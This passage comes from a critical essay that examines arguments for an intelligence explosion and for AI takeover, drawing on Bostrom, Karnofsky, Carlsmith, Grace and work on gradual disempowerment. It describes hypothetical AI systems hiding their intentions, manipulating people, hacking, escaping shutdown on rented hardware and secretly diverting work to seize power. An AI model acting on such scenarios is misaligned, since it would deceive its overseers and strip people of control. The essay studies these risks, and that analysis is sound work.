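Thorstad first asks how fast intelligence must grow to count as an explosion. If it doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which may be too slow. Many writers therefore assume *hyperbolic growth*, which reaches infinity on a definite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousandfold at 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model of world population, which fitted the past well and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

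He gives five reasons for doubt. The first is that such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence. The other four are about what could slow the growth.

- **Good ideas become harder to find.** US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and less than one per billion in the 2000s.
- **One slow step can hold up the rest.** If nine-tenths of a process becomes instant and the last tenth can't be sped up, the whole process is only ten times faster.
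- **Physical limits are close in some areas.** The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- **Performance grows more slowly than computing power.** In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains.

Thorstad's last reason depends on the choice of scale. In chess, every 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade therefore improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon is now growing that way. But he also asks that the measure support the argument for an intelligence explosion. For that, a longer horizon would have to bring a proportionately greater ability to design AI systems, which METR's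 chart doesn't show.

Thorstad also rejects Chalmers's example of Turing. It describes one moment at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns would stay high over a long series. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, and that Turing's machines may not have been able to design anything. This last point is more damaging to the loop because, if *G* is design ability, the example would have to show that better designers produce machines that are themselves better designers.

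There is strong evidence that ideas become harder to find, but it doesn't settle whether a loop would explode. Thorstad cites research on Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 1971 to 2014, semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive, and companies kept up the pace by spending far more on it. Those 43 years contain about 21.5 doublings, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. An ordinary research budget eventually won't grow fast enough to meet that need. But if every doubling also doubled the number of researchers, progress would accelerate, because the supply of research would grow by 100% each time and the amount needed by only 14%.

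### Returns to research effort

Economists who study this loop usually do so without referring to intelligence. They ask how much research AI systems can do, how much progress it produces, and whether that progress adds enough research capacity to keep the loop going. *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which summarises an earlier study by Yudkowsky, calls the issue "reinvestable returns on cognitive investments".

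*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a report from Forethought, argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. It treats AI as a supply of research effort and considers how much that effort would grow after AI reaches parity with human researchers. On this view, progress can be uneven, because chemistry and biology need not each advance by a century in the same years.

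METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) introduces a paper in which nine economists work through simple models of how AI may accelerate AI research. The introduction's two writers are interested in this feedback loop because they want to know whether AI capabilities will grow faster than they have over the past five years.

A simple model shows what decides the outcome. Suppose AI systems do all AI research, the number of computers stays fixed, and only the software improves. The software counts as doubling when the same computers can do twice as much research with it. If the first doubling takes a year, the time for the rest depends on how much more research each one needs than the last. The *returns to research effort* are the number of times the software doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of the total research done so far.

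| Extra research needed for each doubling | Returns to research effort | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 5.2 | 28 months |
| 100% | 1 | 10 years |
| 150% | 0.76 | 33 years |
| 300% | 0.5 | 1,023 years |

Each doubling takes less time than the one before if returns are above 1, and more time if they are below 1, though the systems still keep improving. The first row uses the figure from Moore's law, and the figure for software may be quite different. Chips also need factories, which researchers can't speed up just by thinking faster.

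The problem of rescaling has a better answer in this model than an appeal to intuition. A doubling of the software's level has a definite meaning because it doubles the amount of research done. If someone relabelled the level with logarithms, the same research would still happen on the same dates.

But the model assumes that research effort comes in interchangeable units. We can count a new system as ten old ones if it does the work of ten, but not if it has an idea that no number of old systems would ever have had. The model also treats a million average researchers as equal to some number of brilliant ones, which may be roughly right for running experiments but quite wrong for deciding which experiments are worth running. Measuring effort therefore raises the same difficulty of comparing quality with quantity as Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence.

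### Is AI research becoming self-amplifying?

Programming is the obvious candidate for *G*, because AI systems are software and AI companies already use them to write software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's staff wrote code themselves from 2021 to 2023, that early chatbots then supplied short snippets, and that agents later wrote whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of Claude Code, and that code output per person has risen eightfold.

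Eight times as much code can produce much less than eight times as much progress. Suppose programming took half the time in AI research and became eight times faster, while everything else stayed the same. The research would then take 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56%, as long as before, so it would be only 1.8 times as fast. Some of the extra code may also not be worth having.

Anthropic published a more direct measure in September 2026, an index of how much of its AI research and development is automated. By its own models' ratings, the share that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. If that 26% no longer took any human time and nothing else changed, people could finish the same work about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic also reported that month that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR's visiting researchers gave a higher estimate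 in November, very roughly twice the earlier pace of development.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, with people still directing the work. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its researchers now use agents much more. A chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to around $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

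But spending measures only what goes into research. A company could spend $600 a day on agents that save an hour or on agents that save a week. Ramez Naam argues that success on OpenAI's real research tasks has improved much more slowly than the benchmarks predict. If he is right, benchmark scores are a poor measure of *G*, because the loop depends on the research that actually gets done.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, offers a cleaner measure. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 successive improvements have made the training 33 times faster, an average of about 4.4% each. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that a 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, and that most of that time went into ideas that failed.

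METR then gave six AI models the same task, with budgets of up to $10,000, starting from a version that people had already optimised heavily. At the rate people had achieved, $10,000 would buy a speedup of about 4%. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. A test like this could eventually measure returns to research effort without any scale of intelligence, because training time is measured in familiar units and the goal stays the same. But this test covers one small model, and a trick that speeds up its training may not work on a large one.

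Together, these figures are good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but much weaker evidence that the skill is self-amplifying. If AI makes every future project twice as fast, the pace of progress doubles once and then stays steady. In a self-amplifying loop, each faster project must produce a better system that makes the next project faster still. Showing this would take several generations of systems, with separate records of how much research each one did and how much more research each advance required. It would also require separating the effect of better AI from the effect of the extra chips and staff that the companies have been adding at the same time.

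### What else rises with it?

If ability in programming or AI research did explode, the results would depend on which other abilities grew with it. Chalmers mentions the abilities to do science, make weapons, keep the peace and be happy. He finds it more plausible that a self-amplifying skill would bring greater ability in science than that it would bring greater happiness.

Existing AI systems give mixed evidence on whether abilities improve together. Their scores on different tests mostly rise together, but perhaps only because companies pay for many improvements at once. METR's staff did not find the AI evaluations designed by recent models useful. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this gap could slow the loop of AI improving AI, as well as leaving other abilities behind.

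The indirect route, in which *G* brings the ability to create systems with *H*, is more promising for those who expect a wide explosion. A system that excels at AI research could train a second system in chemistry without knowing much chemistry. The engineers behind AlphaFold did something similar with proteins. But skill in designing AI systems doesn't by itself supply the data needed to train them. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out, and AlphaGo could play millions of games in which the rules decided the winner.

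How far the indirect route reaches therefore depends partly on how easily a designer can tell whether a new system is better. A computer can check a program or a proof in seconds. A designer may have to wait ten years to learn whether a system gives good advice about a ten-year investment, or rely on a simulation that could be wrong. A company can test persuasion on thousands of customers in an afternoon, but a general can't test a strategy by fighting many real wars. An explosion in AI research could quickly improve persuasion and leave military strategy mostly untested.

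## Does greater intelligence bring power over humans?

Even if AI systems become far better than people at research, persuasion and much else, they would still need to use those abilities to take control from people who want to keep it. Defenders of the takeover argument usually support this step by pointing to what humans did to the other apes.

### The comparison with apes

Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* by comparing humans with other animals, which have stronger muscles and sharper claws but less clever brains. He thinks a modest advantage in general intelligence led us to develop language, technology and complex social organisation, and that the advantage compounded as each generation built on the last. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and he expects our fate to depend on a machine superintelligence in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell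 calls this the "gorilla problem". Bostrom adds that we have the advantage of building the machines, but he thinks we will probably get only one chance to do it safely.

The comparison between humans and gorillas shows that a fairly small difference between brains can precede an enormous difference in power. It doesn't show which abilities led to that power, or whether machines would have them. Mike Brock, who objects to treating intelligence as a quantity, complained in September 2026 that the comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness instead of an explanation. He wants to know what the machine could do, and how that would give it power over people who might oppose it.

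The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised two other problems in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's book. He argued that a much larger increase in brain size came before humans appeared and brought no comparable gain in power. He also suggested that a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't rule over mice.

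### Brains or culture?

Bostrom's own figures suggest that brains are only part of the explanation. A few hundred thousand years ago, human productive capacity took about a million years to grow enough to support another million people. By 5000 BC this took two centuries, and Bostrom calculates that the world economy now grows by the same amount every ninety minutes. Growth has therefore become about a million times faster since 5000 BC, although people's brains have hardly changed. There are now more people, and they have inherited far more knowledge and equipment.

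The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the best-known case that humans owe their success to culture. He argues that we succeed by learning things from one another that nobody could work out alone, and that we are not especially good at surviving by our own wits. European explorers often starved in places where local people lived well. In 1861, for example, Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior while living largely on nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless it is prepared the way the local Yandruwandha people prepared it.

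In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested whether young children are better than apes at everything or mainly at learning from others. They gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, such as keeping track of a hidden reward after someone moved it. The social tasks involved copying a solution, communicating, and working out what another person was looking at or trying to do. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

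| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children led only in the social half of the table, but they should have led in both halves if humans simply had more general intelligence. When the task was to pull in a reward with a stick, 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of the children. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that children use these skills to acquire most of the other abilities that adults have and apes lack.

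The size of the social gap depends heavily on one task, social learning. It makes up a third of the social score but had only three trials, and without it the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The children also did better than the chimpanzees on the three causality tasks that didn't require using a tool. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctively human ability might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

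The tests may also miss some of the benefits of large brains. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which have much smaller brains than apes, and were surprised that the monkeys' results were largely comparable to those of apes. As its title suggests, *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results for a bird.

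Culture and individual intelligence may also have evolved together. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared zoo-housed Sumatran orangutans, a sociable species, with zoo-housed Bornean orangutans, which are more solitary. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems. We would expect this if a species with more chances to learn from others also evolves to learn better alone, though two species can differ for many other reasons.

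The cultural explanation gives us less reason to expect that a single very clever machine would be powerful. A lone genius without tools or allies might do no better than Burke and Wills. But current AI systems learn from an enormous written record of human culture, and one copy of a program can pass on what it has learned to other copies exactly. A participant in the reading group argued that if better cultural transmission made humans powerful, then machines with more bandwidth, storage and recall could be very powerful too. On this view, the ape comparison still gives us reason to worry, but about populations of machines that share knowledge.

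### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom did try to identify the abilities that would matter. *Superintelligence 8* summarises his list of six "superpowers" as follows.

| Ability | What it could be used for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Gaining support and escaping human control |
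| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the rest |

A system wouldn't need to start with all the skills required to gain power over humans. One that was very good at AI research could build the social skills it lacked, and one with enough money could pay people to do what it couldn't. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, a system that has gone through an intelligence explosion makes a long-term plan and hides its intentions until it no longer needs to. If it gets far enough ahead, it has what he calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination.

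An ability counts as a "superpower" here only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. A system could be a better hacker than any person alive and still not qualify, because the world's security teams, with their own software, might together be better. This standard is harder to meet than the one in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. It also doesn't require an overall score for intelligence, since we could in principle compare each ability separately.

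Bostrom also argues that a patient, careful and internally coordinated agent with no opponents could eventually take over much of the accessible universe with quite modest abilities, perhaps no greater than humanity's. An agent needs much less ability when it has no opponents, so this argument is weak evidence about an AI system that still has to defeat some.

### Intelligence as steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares connect intelligence to power more directly. According to a *Book Review* of their *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards a chosen outcome. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists the book's three explicit premises: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans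 to prevent this will fail.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how an AI system would win. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the details, much as we can expect a chess champion to beat a beginner without knowing any of the moves. This is a fair point about chess, where both players start with the same pieces, but a champion who started with only a king could not win, however weak the opponent. So we also need to know something about the AI system's starting position. Lawfare's list of questions that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open reasonably includes whether a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with ours) would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

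Power is then part of what "intelligence" means, as it is in the draft treaty on the book's website, so high scores in mathematics and programming don't establish that a system is more intelligent in the relevant sense. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that a system can get better at prediction without getting better at steering. A weather model that could run its own experiments would make better forecasts, but it wouldn't thereby control the weather. The article also points out that markets count as intelligent by this definition, since they both predict and steer. That need not be much of a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, because markets do greatly influence what people do.

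### Authority and trust

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a problem with defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. By that definition, the most intelligent people alive would seem to be Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. If we define it as skill with abstract ideas instead, the most intelligent people are often physicists, who don't have that kind of power.

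Comparing people's intelligence by the power they gain is fair only if they start from the same position, as with any score for achieving goals. Stalin's power in 1940 is poor evidence of his intelligence because he already controlled a state, though how he came to control it would still be relevant.

Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy mislead us about power because they reward strategic reasoning in isolation. In real life, he argues, power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate. Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals because its benefits spread. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but a country with many people like him built a global empire. Patel therefore expects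 automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and thinks this is more likely than a single AI outthinking the world.

His examples show that intelligence isn't enough for power, but it could still be a major cause. Suppose power depends equally on four unrelated traits, say intelligence, ambition, charm and luck, each following a bell curve. In a population of a million, the most powerful person would on average be about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, an IQ of about 136. Roughly 7,500 people would be more intelligent than that person but less powerful.

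In this model, a system with average ambition, charm and luck could match that person if its intelligence were nearly 10 standard deviations above the mean. But this works only if a surplus of one trait can make up for a lack of another. If an office is open only to citizens, an AI system can't be elected to it, however intelligent it is. The system would have to work through a person who could hold the office and who might stop cooperating.

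Readers of Patel's argument replied that AI collectives could have the advantages he describes. Copies of a system can share memories and skills with fewer barriers than people face, so they might cooperate better than any human organisation. This seems right about trust between machines, but people have to grant machines authority over them. They may well grant it to firms and advisers that serve them well. Whether machines could gain control gradually in this way depends more on how many there are and what we let them do than on how intelligent any of them is.

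### Capability without power

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose replacing "intelligence" with two concepts, capability and power, where power is the ability to modify one's environment. They complain that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded people's reasoning about advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

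Narayanan and Kapoor describe the usual argument as a chain from greater capability to greater power to loss of control. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* identifies the step from capability to power as the main point of disagreement. People who fear superintelligence tend to treat more capable systems as more powerful, and so concentrate on keeping control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions can let capability grow without handing over power. For instance, a bank could use a model that is excellent at finding fraud without letting it move money.

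This distinction makes the missing premise easy to see but doesn't show that it is false. People may give capable systems money, passwords and control of machinery to get the most work out of them. A system might also be able to take these things without permission, which is why Bostrom's list includes hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction fits the fraud model much better than a model that can break into the bank's payment system.

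They also question whom we should compare AI with, since humans use tools, including AI. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. The takeover argument does have to compare AI with people who have computers, armies and laws. But these people's AI tools will help them only if the tools are good enough and keep working for them.

### Persuasion as a test case

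Persuasion is one of the abilities most closely related to power, and the evidence on it is unusually good. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

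| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned to practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. An analysis that measured the AI's effect separately in each study put its lead at 6.0 points before this coaching and 4.1 after it. None of the 275 people assessed individually in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

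The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

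So this advantage looks more like Bostrom's speed superintelligence than his quality superintelligence. The models changed more minds than a world debating champion, measured in points of agreement per conversation, and we can see this without deciding which was more intelligent. The advantage remained even though people had prepared for it.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and talking to an AI raised them by 21.3 pence. This shows that the effect isn't limited to what people say on questionnaires, though the sums were small.

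When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they found no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

These results show that AI can beat experts at a skill relevant to power, but the skill shown falls well short of a superpower in Bostrom's sense. The participants had agreed to a text conversation with a stranger, which typically lasted 14 minutes. A guard or a general might refuse to talk, or might trust a colleague more. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, and persuading someone to make a small gift to charity hardly tests that prediction. Rival groups could also use equally persuasive models against each other.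 Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the advantage might then go to the companies that build the models and decide what the models will argue for.

### What thinking can't speed up

On some tasks, even a much more intelligent system could do little better than humans. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes computational limits on human performance, as in chess, from intrinsic limits, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. More computing power helps a great deal with chess, but it helps less when performance can't get much better or when nobody has run the necessary experiments. He thinks most tasks are not like chess.

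Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow rapidly, are hard to predict far ahead. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather ten times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only about 6.6 days, and measuring it a million times more precisely adds about 40. Better reasoning can't recover details that nobody measured. If wars and elections are partly chaotic too, even a superb strategist will often be surprised.

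But a system can steer without predicting far ahead. A pilot can't forecast every gust of wind but can still land the plane by correcting its course. Chaos also limits how far both sides in a conflict can predict, so a system that could predict a week further ahead than its opponents might still have a useful advantage.

Experiments and machinery cause a different kind of delay. Narayanan says that AI now needs to learn by doing, and that this took decades with self-driving cars. A system that designed a new weapon would need somewhere to test and build it, and its chips would need electricity from power stations that people run. Hacking is delayed less because a hacker can test an attack on a copy of the target's software within seconds.

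### Abilities and resources

Control depends on how many resources a system has and how well it uses them. In a simple model with invented numbers, each side's strength is its resources multiplied by its effectiveness in a particular conflict, and its chance of winning is its share of the total strength.

| AI's share of resources | AI's effectiveness compared with its opponents | AI's chance of winning |
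|---|---|---|
| 1% | equal | 1% |
| 1% | 10 times | 9% |
| 1% | 99 times | 50% |
| 20% | equal | 20% |
| 20% | 10 times | 71% |

A tenfold advantage in effectiveness matters little if the system has almost no resources, but a great deal once it controls a fifth of them. If its opponents get equally good AI, the advantage disappears and only the resources count. To gain control, a system therefore needs superiority in some set of abilities that matter in the conflict, and access to enough resources to use them. It doesn't need superiority in every domain, and "ten times as effective" needs a unit only for the task at hand, such as networks defended per engineer. The model fails if one side can do something the other can't do at all, since no multiple of effectiveness would describe the difference.

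A system might also use its abilities to increase its share of resources. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 8* worried about an AI that could only trade shares, but did so well enough to acquire a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that people would shut down the stock markets before they let any single trader become so dominant. The money would have value only while other people accepted it, and they could change the rules. But they would have to notice in time and agree to act, which would be harder if the wealth were spread across thousands of firms that all seemed to be doing well.

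## Could AI take over without being superintelligent?

Thousands of AI-run firms could together acquire a large share of the world's wealth without any of them being superintelligent. Several writers base takeover arguments on possibilities like this. One argument relies on the number of AI workers, another on a few abilities, and a third on institutions gradually ceasing to need people. None requires an overall score for intelligence, but each needs a different assumption in its place.

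### Several hundred million workers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs could defeat humanity through numbers, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on Cold Takes. He imagines a system that can do more or less whatever a remote worker can do on a computer, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so when developers finish training, they already have the hardware to run a very large number of copies.

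Karnofsky takes his two inputs from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, adjusted for a system that arrives around 2036. Training takes 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million copies for a year each. That is equal to about 6% of the world's five billion working-age people, and more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves.

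Both inputs are guesses about a system that nobody had built. The table shows how the result changes with them.

| Operations to train | Operations per second to run one copy | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 billion |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 10²⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 3.2 million |

Even the last row gives a larger workforce than any company has. The number of copies running at once also depends on the hardware's speed. Hardware that completed the training in 100 days could run about 1.2 billion copies at once, or perhaps a tenth as many at ten times the speed, if the chips allowed it.

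This argument depends on the number of workers, so it doesn't need a scale of intelligence. It needs a list of jobs that each copy can do about as well as a person. Copies of one model all lack the same skills, so if one copy can't design a useful AI evaluation, a million more probably can't either.

Karnofsky also assumes that the systems are working together to overthrow humanity, and leaves their reasons to other posts. He expects people to try to switch off the servers, but thinks a large population of AI systems could find somewhere safe to operate, for instance on property rented by human allies. He thinks competition between companies or governments wouldn't protect people if the AI systems on every side joined forces. He doesn't think running only a few copies would be safe either, because one that escaped would find plenty of hardware to rent and little competition for it.

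### A few abilities and a motive

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith sets three conditions for a dangerous system. It must outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It must make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It must also understand, about as well as people do, what it could gain by having power over them. AlphaGo fails the last condition because it models only the board.

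Carlsmith accepts that intelligence has many dimensions and says that little in his argument depends on the word. He points out that a mansion can be better to live in than a shack, although houses differ in many ways. Readers who still object can replace "intelligence" with a list of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating.

He divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

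| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
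| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called these numbers unstable. He got results from about 1% to 40% using low and high estimates for the premises, and by May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10%. If we treat the first two premises as certain, multiplying his other four probabilities gives 9.9%.

Current systems only partly meet the ability condition. For example, AI has out-persuaded champion debaters in text conversations, but the condition requires a system that can almost fully automate the task. OpenAI's agents still failed most four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October 2026.

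Carlsmith deliberately set this condition low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening, so much depends on the fifth premise. He thinks many attempts to gain power could fail, but he doesn't assume an intelligence explosion or a single winner. He observes that chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run, even though no one person rules it.

### Losing control by degrees

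Karnofsky's and Carlsmith's arguments both depend on AI systems that seek power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even without any coordinated attempt to take it from them. They think institutions serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people's work and judgment, which limits how badly they can neglect people. If machines take over the work, both kinds of influence weaken.

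In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Businesses mostly produce what people want because people have wages to spend. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to break this connection. Firms that let AI make decisions quickly would outcompete firms that kept people in charge. Workers and employers would also stop investing in skills that AI seemed likely to replace, which would speed up the replacement.

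People could lose influence while getting richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while the share paid for human work falls from 60% to 10%. Workers' total income still rises from 60 to 100. But if the price of land also rises tenfold because AI-run businesses want it, that income buys only a sixth as much land as before. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to afford basic needs in a wealthy economy.

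Governments could change in a similar way. If they relied on taxes from AI companies, they would have less reason to listen to citizens whose work they no longer needed. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, compares such governments to rentier states, which rely on income from resources such as oil. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and says most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have shared a good deal of oil money with citizens while giving them little political power. Those two countries look more like examples of relative disempowerment. Norway has plenty of oil and remains a democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil.

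AI could also produce much of what people read and watch, and provide much of their companionship. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the whole process starts with culture, because people's values guide how they govern the economy and the state. It cites the political effects of social media algorithms as evidence. However, experiments on whether these algorithms change people's political views have had mixed results.

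According to Kulveit and colleagues, these changes would reinforce one another. A government could protect jobs by law, for example, but companies that profited from replacing workers would have more and more money to spend on influencing the law and public opinion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI working alone. If the human on a team mostly approved whatever the AI wrote, important work could drift away from human values while people were still officially doing it.

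This argument depends more on price than on ability. An AI translator can displace a better human translator by charging a hundredth as much. But the argument requires AI to be competitive at almost everything, so jaggedness matters more here than in Carlsmith's argument. If hospitals and power stations still needed human staff, those staff could exert influence by going on strike.

There are also reasons to doubt that being needed protects people much. Slave owners depended on the work of enslaved people and still treated them terribly. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments try hard to please them because they vote. Political rights may protect people better than being needed does, though no country has had to preserve those rights when it needed almost nobody's work.

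*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could lead to unrest, bankruptcies or bans that cut investment in AI. The loss of influence might also be reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence and every realistic way of getting it back. Dependence alone isn't enough, since we depend on banks but can still change the laws that govern them.

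### Grace's counterarguments

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts examines systems only somewhat more capable than the most capable human, so her objections apply to these weaker versions of the threat. She doubts that useful systems need to pursue goals single-mindedly. A system could plan and forecast like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, and never consider seizing the world's resources to do it. She also argues that many goals are short-term. A player who cares only about winning the current timed chess game has no reason to spend years accumulating money.

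Even for a system with long-term goals, taking over the world might be a very inefficient way to achieve them. These are good objections to assuming that a capable system will seek control, but they don't affect the gradual argument, which requires only that businesses and governments keep choosing the cheaper option.

Grace also argues that AI systems will probably not be paid for their work, so their owners would get the proceeds. A system that can't hold property or vote has few ordinary ways to accumulate power. In her view, what matters is how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it goes into gaining power for themselves.

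If one in a hundred of the 317 million copies in Karnofsky's estimate could secretly divert a tenth of its time, those copies would together have 317,000 worker-years for their own plans. That is roughly comparable to the labor that went into the Manhattan Project, which by Grace's figures took a hundred thousand people several years. But the project also had a government's money, laboratories and uranium, and the copies would have to get such resources without anyone noticing.

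Grace expects people to hesitate before using systems they can't trust. Carlsmith is less confident. He imagines scientists who create chimpanzees more intelligent than humans and keep them in a laboratory. If a pandemic broke out and the chimpanzees could quickly design a vaccine, the pressure to use them would be very strong, even if people knew the chimpanzees might seize power given the chance.

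Her broadest objection is that the same argument would apply to corporations. They pursue goals, seek power and do things no individual could, but we don't usually expect them to end human control of the world. One reply is that corporations are made of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign. Gradual disempowerment would remove this protection by replacing those people with AI.

Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

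### Would the copies cooperate?

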